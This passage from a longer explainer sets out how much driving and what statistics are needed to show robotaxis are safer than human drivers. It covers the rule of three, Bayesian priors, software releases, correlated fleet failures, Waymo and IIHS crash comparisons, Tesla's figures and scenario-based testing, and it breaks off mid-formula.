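Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling rides to the public. Their calculations still hold up, but fleets have grown. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles, the smallest of these distances, in about 16 months. It would still need more than fifty years to drive the 11 billion miles.

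Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and the distances shrink accordingly:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
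| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

This is the main reason published comparisons focus on injuries. Injury rates are evidence about death rates only if the two rise and fall together, but a policy could avoid most minor collisions while handling some rare, lethal situation badly.

Takeovers by safety drivers are even more common, but they are a poor measure of safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that better software probably makes safety drivers worse at noticing when to step in. Takeovers could therefore become rarer without the car becoming safer.

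### Which human rate to use

The American death rate rose sharply during the pandemic but has since fallen back to about its 2013 level. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At that rate, the rule of three gives 272 million miles, almost the same as before.

NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. But winter quarters are usually below the yearly figure, so a developer shouldn't rely much on this one. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit whose counts tend to be higher than NHTSA's, estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

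Location makes a bigger difference. Among states where a developer might want to launch, NHTSA's 2025 projections range from 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.50 in Arizona. A developer would need 526 million miles without a death to show that its policy matches Massachusetts drivers, but only 200 million to show that it matches Arizona drivers. Safer human driving makes the test longer because the developer has to rule out a lower death rate.

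Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known, and they acknowledge that this makes their test distances too short. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, which also changes over time. A fleet tested against the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles could have finished its test after the human rate had fallen.

### One release at a time

All these distances assume that the policy stays the same throughout the test, but each release may change it. Suppose that one release stays on the road for eight weeks. At the pace Waymo reported in June, that comes to 32 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit is

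3 ÷ 32 million ≈ 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles,

or over eight times the human rate. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 70% chance of getting through those eight weeks without a death, and a fleet three times as deadly would have a 35% chance. The invented railway-crossing fault, with its three deaths per billion miles, would cause no deaths in 91% of such periods.

A developer would need 68 weeks to drive 272 million miles with an unchanged release. During that time it would have to withhold every improvement to the policy, including fixes for faults it found in the meantime, which would work against safety.

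A total that combines the miles of successive releases would prove less about the current release than it appears to, even if no deaths occurred in those miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles across successive releases by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the number the rule of three requires. But its published totals combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show how many deaths to enter in the formula.

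If the releases have death rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and drive *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on miles, the chance that none of them kills anyone is

exp(−(*r*₁*n*₁ + *r*₂*n*₂ + …)).

A total with no deaths therefore limits the average rate across releases, weighted by miles. If ten releases each drive 32 million miles without a death, for a total of 320 million, the upper limit on their average rate is about 0.94 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly below the rate for human drivers. But if the first nine releases had a true rate of zero, the tenth could have a rate of 9.4 per 100 million miles and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no deaths. Based on mileage alone, the developer can limit the newest release's rate only as tightly as that release's own 32 million miles allow.

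Pooling miles from several releases works if the releases are alike, or at least if the newest is no worse than the others. A developer may have good reasons to believe this, but they have to come from its tests of the new release, because miles driven with older releases can't show how the new one performs.

As Zhao, Robu and colleagues observe, a fatal failure may force a redesign that makes the earlier death data obsolete. If the developer changes the policy after a death, it has to justify counting the miles driven before the change. If it attributes the death to chance and leaves the policy alone, it needs 435 million miles instead of 275 million, and it has to explain to the public why it changed nothing.

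### When deaths come together

The Poisson formula also assumes that what happens on one mile doesn't affect the chances on another. This is roughly right for human drivers, since a drunk driver in Texas doesn't make a tired one in Ohio more dangerous, but it is much more doubtful for a fleet whose cars all run the same release.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions around the city at about the same time. The cars had met the same unusual condition together, and many got stuck in the same way. This caused traffic jams, but a more dangerous fault could also affect many cars at once and cause a string of deaths.

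Suppose some condition arises once every two years, and while it lasts the policy kills someone every 10,000 miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives nearly 24,000 miles an hour on average. If the operator needs three hours to notice and stop the cars, about seven people die. Spread over two years of driving, that is 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles from this fault alone, which is well above the rate for human drivers from all causes. Yet an eight-week record, which covers 32 million miles, has about a 93% chance of missing the condition altogether, because the sample size for this fault is the number of times the condition has arisen, not the number of miles driven.

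The formula needs a small change to allow for this. Suppose fatal events occur at rate *c* per mile and each kills *m* people on average, so that the death rate is *cm*. The chance of no fatal events in *n* miles is exp(−*cn*). The rule of three then limits *c* to 3/*n*, and the limit on the death rate becomes 3*m*/*n*. If the average event kills ten people, the limit is ten times as high as under the simple rule. A clean record can't be used to estimate *m*, because it contains no fatal events.

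A single collision can also kill many people, for example if a car causes a coach crash or derails a train. Suppose a fleet's ordinary crashes kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate, but it also causes a disaster that kills 50 people once every 5 billion miles. Over that distance it would kill 75 people, 25 in ordinary crashes and 50 in the disaster, while human drivers would kill 55, including deaths in the disasters they cause. At Waymo's current pace, 5 billion miles would take 24 years, so the fleet could easily look twice as safe as human drivers for a decade or more while being more dangerous.

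Shared software also has an advantage, because an operator can stop every car after the first death, which nobody can do with human drivers. If the operator in the example with seven deaths stopped the fleet within 20 minutes instead of three hours, the average number of deaths would be less than one. A count of death-free miles doesn't measure how quickly the operator notices a problem, which can matter as much as how often the problem occurs.

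The calculation in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes the assessor's doubt that tests are statistically independent, so the assessor doesn't have to accept or reject the assumption outright. This is more honest than ignoring the problem, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt is appropriate for a fleet that has never had a serious shared failure.

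### Starting from what the developer already believes

The RAND calculation uses only the road record. Developers object that they know a good deal about a car before it carries anyone. Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible death rates, and then adjust each probability in proportion to how well that rate predicts the record.

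Engineers debated this question about aircraft long before cars. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that such requirements for software-based systems prompted their 1993 paper on what testing can establish. That paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, includes a result about a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely.

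In terms of miles, that prior plus *n* clean miles gives each rate *r* a probability density of *n* exp(−*rn*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* miles over all those rates gives

*n* ÷ (*n* + *t*).

If *t* equals *n*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a certain time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have even that much confidence in a billion failure-free hours, someone would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

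Claiming a lower failure rate than testing can show requires a stronger prior belief that the system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the available sources of such belief, such as good engineering practice and experience with earlier systems, could close a gap this large. The gap is smaller for cars. At 25 mph, the American death rate works out to about 275 deaths per billion hours, so the standard for a robotaxi is a few hundred times looser than the one for aircraft. A large fleet can come close to demonstrating that it meets this standard by driving, so the argument depends less on prior belief.

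The flat prior gives almost exactly the RAND answer of 275 million miles. A more favourable prior requires fewer miles, but the developer has to defend it. A complete prior is a curve covering every possible death rate, and nobody has good grounds for choosing its exact shape. When the record contains few or no deaths, that shape can largely determine the conclusion.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way around this called conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only the beliefs it can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. In the main example, the developer aims for a death rate ε a hundred times lower than the human rate *p*. Before road testing, it believes with probability θ that it has reached that goal, but it makes no claim about how the remaining probability,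 1 − θ, is spread over worse rates.

With a clean record, the least favourable arrangement puts all of θ exactly at the goal and all the rest just above the human rate. A car only slightly worse than human drivers is harder to expose by driving than a terrible one, so assuming it is the cautious choice. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((*p* − ε)*n*).

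For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

*n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (*p* − ε).

Zhao and colleagues give the distances for a prior belief of 10% and one of 90%, and the other rows here follow from the formula:

| Belief beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles needed to show it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
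| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The bottom row shows how much the required mileage depends on the prior. A developer who is already 95% sure that its car meets the stricter goal doesn't need to drive any miles to be 95% sure that it meets the looser standard. For a developer who starts out 90% sure, driving 69 million miles without a death only about doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would complete that many miles without a death almost half the time.

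According to Zhao and colleagues, a 90% belief could come mainly from simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning, since engineers can verify these by established methods. They also suggest considering what fraction of similar systems, with similar evidence behind them, later proved free of dangerous faults. Failure-free simulation could strengthen the belief further.

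It is hard to justify 90% confidence with any of these. A simple subsystem can stop the car for an obstacle it detects, but many fatal errors involve driving into a space at the wrong moment, and stopping on a freeway can itself be dangerous. There are too few driverless fleets for a meaningful track record, and none has driven far enough to confirm that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Simulation helps only to the extent that it resembles real driving. A developer might reasonably be 90% sure that its car is somewhat safer than human drivers, but being that sure of a hundredfold improvement before any road testing seems ambitious.

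Under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million the RAND method requires. The developer claimed only that its car was at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, so after a death the least favourable prior that fits this claim puts 90% of the probability on a nearly perfect car, one that kills once in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death shifts the probability heavily towards the other 10% of the prior. The developer could avoid some of this by defending a more specific belief, but that requires more evidence.

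Zhao and colleagues show that no single prior is the most pessimistic for every question. An assessor who chooses the most pessimistic prior for one measure, such as the average death rate, and uses it for another can get an overly optimistic answer.

Incomplete records can also mislead an assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows or overrides the car's planned path. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the number of mistakes, even an assessor who tries to be conservative may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

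### How much a new release costs

The same method can replace the all-or-nothing assumption behind pooling. Zhao and colleagues add a second belief, φ, which is the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose that the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and that the developer started with the 90% belief in its goal. The new version then needs the following clean miles of its own before the developer can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

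| Belief that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed on the new version | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | 42 weeks |

If the developer is completely certain, old miles count as much as new ones. A doubt of only 1% adds about five weeks, a large part of an eight-week release. With a doubt of 20%, the developer needs more miles than it would have needed to test the old version from scratch. This is because the 90% belief applied to the old version and carries over to the new one only through φ.

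Beyond a certain point, more clean miles on the old version increase the distance the new one must drive. A very long clean record makes it likely that the old version was extremely safe, but the new version could still be much worse, as the developer has admitted, and no number of old miles can rule that out.

A less demanding approach is to make a claim only about the near future. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of completing a limited period without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why a claim about a shorter period is easier to defend. With a flat prior, a release that has driven 32 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving another 32 million without one, but an 89% chance of driving the next 4 million without one. The developer can add cars as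 the record grows, but if a new release might be worse than the last one, the developer can defend a claim only for a shorter period.

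## What crash comparisons with human drivers show

Because deaths are so rare, comparisons with human drivers rely mostly on injuries. Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison on its Safety Impact Hub web page. According to its latest figures, which run through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, though that figure is based on about three crashes.

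### Making the two records comparable

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Waymo takes its own cars' crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of driverless developers, and their rider-only miles from its own records. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes.

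The crash rates for a fleet and for human drivers must both count crashed vehicles, because a fleet's record has an entry for each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The comparable human figure is therefore 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about 75% more dangerous than they are.

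NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides human drivers' police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

Minor bumps are much harder to compare. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) looked at crashes of every kind in San Francisco and found 14.1 per million miles for driverless Waymos, against 15.5 for human Uber drivers. The two rates are close, but Waymo's comes from only 14 crashes in about a million miles, and developers at the time had to report any physical contact. Of the Waymo crashes on the hub for which the change in speed can be estimated, 41% still changed neither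 vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. The same paper found about 60 crashes per million miles for Cruise, a rival that has since closed, so a good record for Waymo doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into oncoming traffic and struck a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). A crash like this can count against Waymo even if the serious injury happened before anything touched its car. The human figures also include such crashes, so the comparison is still fair. But it measures how often Waymos are involved in crashes with serious injuries, including injuries the driving policy didn't cause.

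### Three crashes where human drivers would have had 58

In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers that covered 56.7 million rider-only miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's *New Study*, a summary of the paper, reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo attributes much of the intersection result to how well its cars respond to drivers who run red lights.

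Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were down 85%, though Waymo acknowledged that there were few of them. At the hub's current human rate of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction implies about two for Waymo. With a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.24 to 7.2 crashes over the same distance, so the true reduction could have been as small as 40% or as large as 98%.

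The hub now covers 271.3 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's headline figures are percentages and numbers of crashes avoided, but the counts follow from them. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 94.82%, human drivers would have had

55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58,

and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
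|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution and don't include any uncertainty in the human rate. In the bottom row, three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap.

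Waymo's count of serious crashes has stayed at three for some time. Its figures to December 2025 showed a 92% reduction, or 35 fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers. Its June 2026 update, with data to March, showed a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer. Both sets of figures also imply three crashes. So the fleet drove about 100 million more miles in six months without adding a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance.

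That is impressive, but the data for the latest months may be incomplete. Waymo puts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a June 2026 collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, where a fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, yet the crash appears to be missing from the count. Adding it would bring the count to four and the reduction to 93%, so a few late reports wouldn't change the conclusion much.

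### Insurance claims as a measure of fault

Insurers have to decide who pays for a crash, so liability claims are a rough guide to who caused it. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the human baseline, which Waymo (2024) says came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

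Insurance-Canada.ca reports that Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, both of which were still open. Based on the percentage reductions, human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. Because the counts are so small, the reduction could be from 77% to 95% for property damage and from 71% to 99% for injuries. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions fell only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

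The quality of the human driver matters more. In an earlier Swiss Re study, trained drivers who drove Waymo's vehicles by hand for 14.4 million miles had 45% fewer injury claims than the baseline and 34% fewer property claims (Insurance Journal, 2023). Ordinary careful driving is therefore already much safer than the human average, and new laws in Europe and elsewhere use careful drivers as the standard. Together, the two results imply that driverless Waymos had about 85% fewer injury claims than the trained drivers (0.08 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.15). This is only a rough estimate because the miles came from different times and places, but it is probably the best public evidence that Waymo meets the stricter standard for everyday crashes.

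### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the developers' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

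Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes that injured or killed someone was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The estimates agree less closely within San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues' injury rates imply a reduction of 76% and the hub gives 90%. Teoh and colleagues' human benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice seems fairer for a taxi fleet. Still, both benchmarks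 are reasonable, and they differ so much that the exact percentage isn't very reliable.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside to injure. This can't be the main explanation for the low figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which they deployed also fell by 82%.

Nearly half of Waymo's recent California mileage carried no rider, according to Hubbard's figures, so moving a passenger one mile takes about 1.9 miles of driving. If that ratio held in every city, the reduction in injury crashes per mile of passenger travel would be about 66% instead of 82%. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a person choosing between a robotaxi and their own car.

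### Deaths so far

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died, according to an online tracker of Waymo's 2025 incidents. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Neither death is evidence of an error by the driving policy.

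How many would human drivers have had? Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.) Over 271.3 million miles, that makes about six. If Waymo's true total is two, the chance that a fleet with the human rate would have done as well or better is

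exp(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 0.06,

just short of the usual 5% standard. With a third fatal crash it would be 15%. Waymo says on the hub that it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and this rough calculation bears that out.

The two fatal crashes may also be two of the three serious crashes in the hub's count. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes a November 2023 crash in which a driver fleeing the police sideswiped a Waymo in San Francisco and then hit two pedestrians, seriously injuring one. Adding this crash to the two fatal ones would match the hub's total and its split between cities, with two in San Francisco and one around Phoenix.

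If so, human drivers in other vehicles set off all of Waymo's serious crashes. That is good news about the policy, but it also means the record contains no fatal error by the policy itself, which is the event a safety case most needs to rule out. Driving 271 million miles without such an error limits its average rate only as tightly as the rule of three allows, and those miles combine many releases of the policy.

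### From fewer injuries to fewer deaths

It is tempting to reason that if injury crashes are down 82%, deaths must be down by about as much. That would give Waymo one fatal crash where human drivers would have six. The reasoning works only if the same share of injury crashes is fatal for both:

fatal crashes = injury crashes × share that are fatal.

There are decent reasons to think Waymo's share is lower. On the hub, 88 of its 183 injury crashes (48%) are between vehicles travelling one behind the other, compared with about 17% for human drivers. In most of these, another driver seems to have hit the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that 48 were of this kind, half of them while the Waymo was stopped at a sign or a light. Such crashes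 cause neck injuries more often than deaths. Waymo's cars also remove two of the main causes of fatal crashes, because they have no human driver who might be drunk and are designed to keep to the speed limit.

Waymo has tried to study deaths more directly by reconstructing fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own system in them. The simulated system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the system avoids the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause. But every one of those crashes began with a human mistake, so the set can't include a crash that only a computer would cause.

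A learned policy could have such failures. A person who notices a pedestrian late will usually still brake, which turns many possible deaths into injuries, but a policy that fails to recognise the pedestrian may carry on at full speed. Something similar happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. Hardly any human driver would do that, and nobody would have expected it from a benchmark of human crashes.

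Such failures can add few injury crashes and still raise the number of fatal ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, six of them fatal. Over the same distance, a policy has 180 ordinary injury crashes, one of them fatal, and another 12 in which it fails to brake, six of them fatal. The policy has 81% fewer injury crashes than the human drivers, but seven fatal crashes instead of six.

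A fault this common would show up in a count like Waymo's, because it would add a dozen severe crashes to a total of three. If it were ten times rarer, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no crash from it in 271 million miles. This rarer fault would increase injury crashes by less than 1% but fatal crashes by more than half. The policy would still kill fewer people than human drivers do, but a developer that relied on injury statistics would not know that one fault caused over a third of the deaths.

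The serious-crash figures help with this only partly. Their upper limit of 8.8 crashes includes fatal ones, and the statistics don't rule out that most of the 8.8 would be fatal. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes. If the hub counts both known deaths, two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, compared with roughly one in ten for human drivers, but three crashes are too few to estimate the ratio of fatal to serious crashes reliably.

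### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reports the common complaints that severe crashes are few, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The concern about company data is fair in principle, because a developer that chooses the benchmark can choose one it will beat. Since June 2025 the hub has focused on severe outcomes, where Waymo does best. But Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage for others to check, still offers the figures for minor crashes as downloads, and used police data that anyone can request. The IIHS study reached a similar result by a different method. Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage, and an error in it would affect every crash rate, including the one in the IIHS study.

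Waymo's use of mapped roads limits where the result applies. The comparison is with people driving in the same cities, so easy roads don't give Waymo an unfair advantage, but the figures are weak evidence about snow, country roads or cities it has not yet entered. Freeways are a more pressing case because Waymo already drives on them and the hub's human benchmark excludes them. Speeds there are higher, so the ratio of deaths to injuries could be quite different.

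Waymo's cars can ask a remote human for advice in confusing situations, and Waymo replies to critics that this has always been part of its design. That is a good defence of the service's record but a weaker one of the driving policy, because nobody can tell from crash rates how the policy would have done without the advice, or how it will do if the fleet outgrows the staff who give it or loses its connection to them.

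Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, has criticised the industry's safety claims and compared robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo agrees that such a comparison would be informative but says the public data are too limited to make it across a wide range of outcomes. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a better average safety record doesn't make a car acceptably safe if it also does things that would be negligent in a human driver. The hub contains no data that would answer this objection. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the hub's crash counts, though it may have come close to killing a child.

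The hub's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to drive on, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The human benchmark also leaves out untouched vehicles, which is fair for most kinds of driving. But it favours Waymo if its cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, and the same review found that Waymo's biggest mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place.

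### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes crash rates for customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance software. In late 2025 it claimed about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general. Tesla's figure is equivalent to about 0.2 major collisions per million miles, where a major collision is roughly one that sets off an airbag. Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars is 0.05 per million miles.

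Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Waymo is four times safer. Tesla's customers drive on different roads across the whole country, including many freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. More importantly, they are supposed to watch and be ready to take over. Tesla's rate therefore measures the driver and the software combined, and nobody can work out from it how the software would perform alone. Drivers may prevent many of the software's worst errors from becoming collisions by taking the wheel, but some collisions may happen because supervising is dull and the driver stops paying attention. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes both this loss of attention and the tendency to trust such systems too much.

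Tesla's driverless robotaxis would allow a proper comparison with Waymo, and Tesla has to report their crashes to NHTSA. But no federal rule requires a company to publish its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and IIHS says that only Waymo does so voluntarily. A first result would not take much driving. At the hub's human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet's injury crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

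## Scenario coverage and the situations no one listed

Crash records contain only errors that have already happened on the road. To find a fatal error before it kills anyone, developers list traffic situations, which they call scenarios, and test the car in each one instead of driving millions of miles waiting for something dangerous to happen. But the people and data used to make the list limit its quality, and the tests give no direct evidence about situations missing from it.

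### From a sentence to a test

PEGASUS, a research project funded by the German economics ministry, helped establish scenario-based testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the project divided the continuous space of possible traffic into manageable pieces for use in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard, also bases its safety evaluation on scenarios.

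People think up scenarios in words, but computers need numbers to run them. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) therefore defines three levels of detail. One of these, the functional scenario, is a description in ordinary language, such as "on a motorway, a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". Experts can read it, debate it and notice what is missing, such as motorcycles.

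A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. For the cut-in, some of the parameters might look like this (the values are invented):

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20 to 35 metres per second | 30 |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 15 to 35 metres per second | 22 |
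| Gap when it crosses the line | 5 to 50 metres | 20 |
| Time it takes to change lanes | 2 to 6 seconds | 3 |

Six more parameters could be how hard the other car then brakes, the lane width, the sharpness of the curve, the road's grip, the brightness of the sky and the distance to the vehicle behind. Engineers can also assign probabilities to values within the ranges, since drivers leave 40-metre gaps more often than 5-metre ones, and rule out impossible combinations. A concrete scenario becomes a test case once someone specifies what the car should do.

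In this scenario, the automated car is closing on the other car at 8 metres per second. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier pedestrian example, it needs a gap of about 8.6 metres to brake in time, if the other car keeps its speed. It has 20 metres, so it should pass the test. If the gap were 5 metres, no policy could avoid the collision by braking alone, and failing the test would not be evidence of a fault.

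*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that test designers often choose scenarios that reveal little about the automated car's driving. It cites a manual review of 192 crashes produced by one test generator, in which reviewers attributed 151 to the simulated vehicles around the car. Tests can also be too easy. Suppose the automated car and another car approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. If one starts more than 10 metres closer to that point than the other, they will miss each other even if the automated car ignores the other car.

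### Ten billion versions of one cut-in

If engineers try ten values of each of the ten parameters, they get ten billion concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, that is about 9,500 years of driving. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would need nearly a year to test one release on this one functional scenario.

Testers therefore sample the values. They group values that should produce similar behaviour, test the ends of the ranges, or make sure every pair of values occurs together at least once. Covering every pair takes only about 120 tests. But if a fault appears only with three particular values, say a short gap, a wet road and a low sun, those tests include at most 120 of the 1,000 possible combinations of the three parameters, so they have at best a 12% chance of finding it. Menzel and colleagues note that sampling methods like these are systematic but don't establish how much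 coverage is enough.

Testing by mileage requires huge distances, so one proposal is to work out how many scenarios would be equivalent. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* did this and found that developers would need roughly ten times as many scenarios as they could feasibly simulate. Faster computers and better sampling might close that gap, though the estimate depends on its assumptions.

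The number of tests is a poor measure of coverage. Li and colleagues describe a tool that generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in crashes. Only four of the 52 were distinct, because the rest varied only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

A test may also stop being useful when the policy changes. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a car that moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. The next version keeps a larger distance, so it passes the same test without ever changing lanes, and the developer learns nothing about how it changes lanes.

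### Adding up the risk

Scenarios differ greatly in how much they matter. For each scenario *i* on the list, let *e_i* be how often the car meets it per mile (the exposure), *p_i* the chance that the car then crashes, and *s_i* the average number of deaths per crash (the severity). The expected number of deaths per mile is

*R* = Σ_i *e_i* *p_i* *s_i* + *U*,

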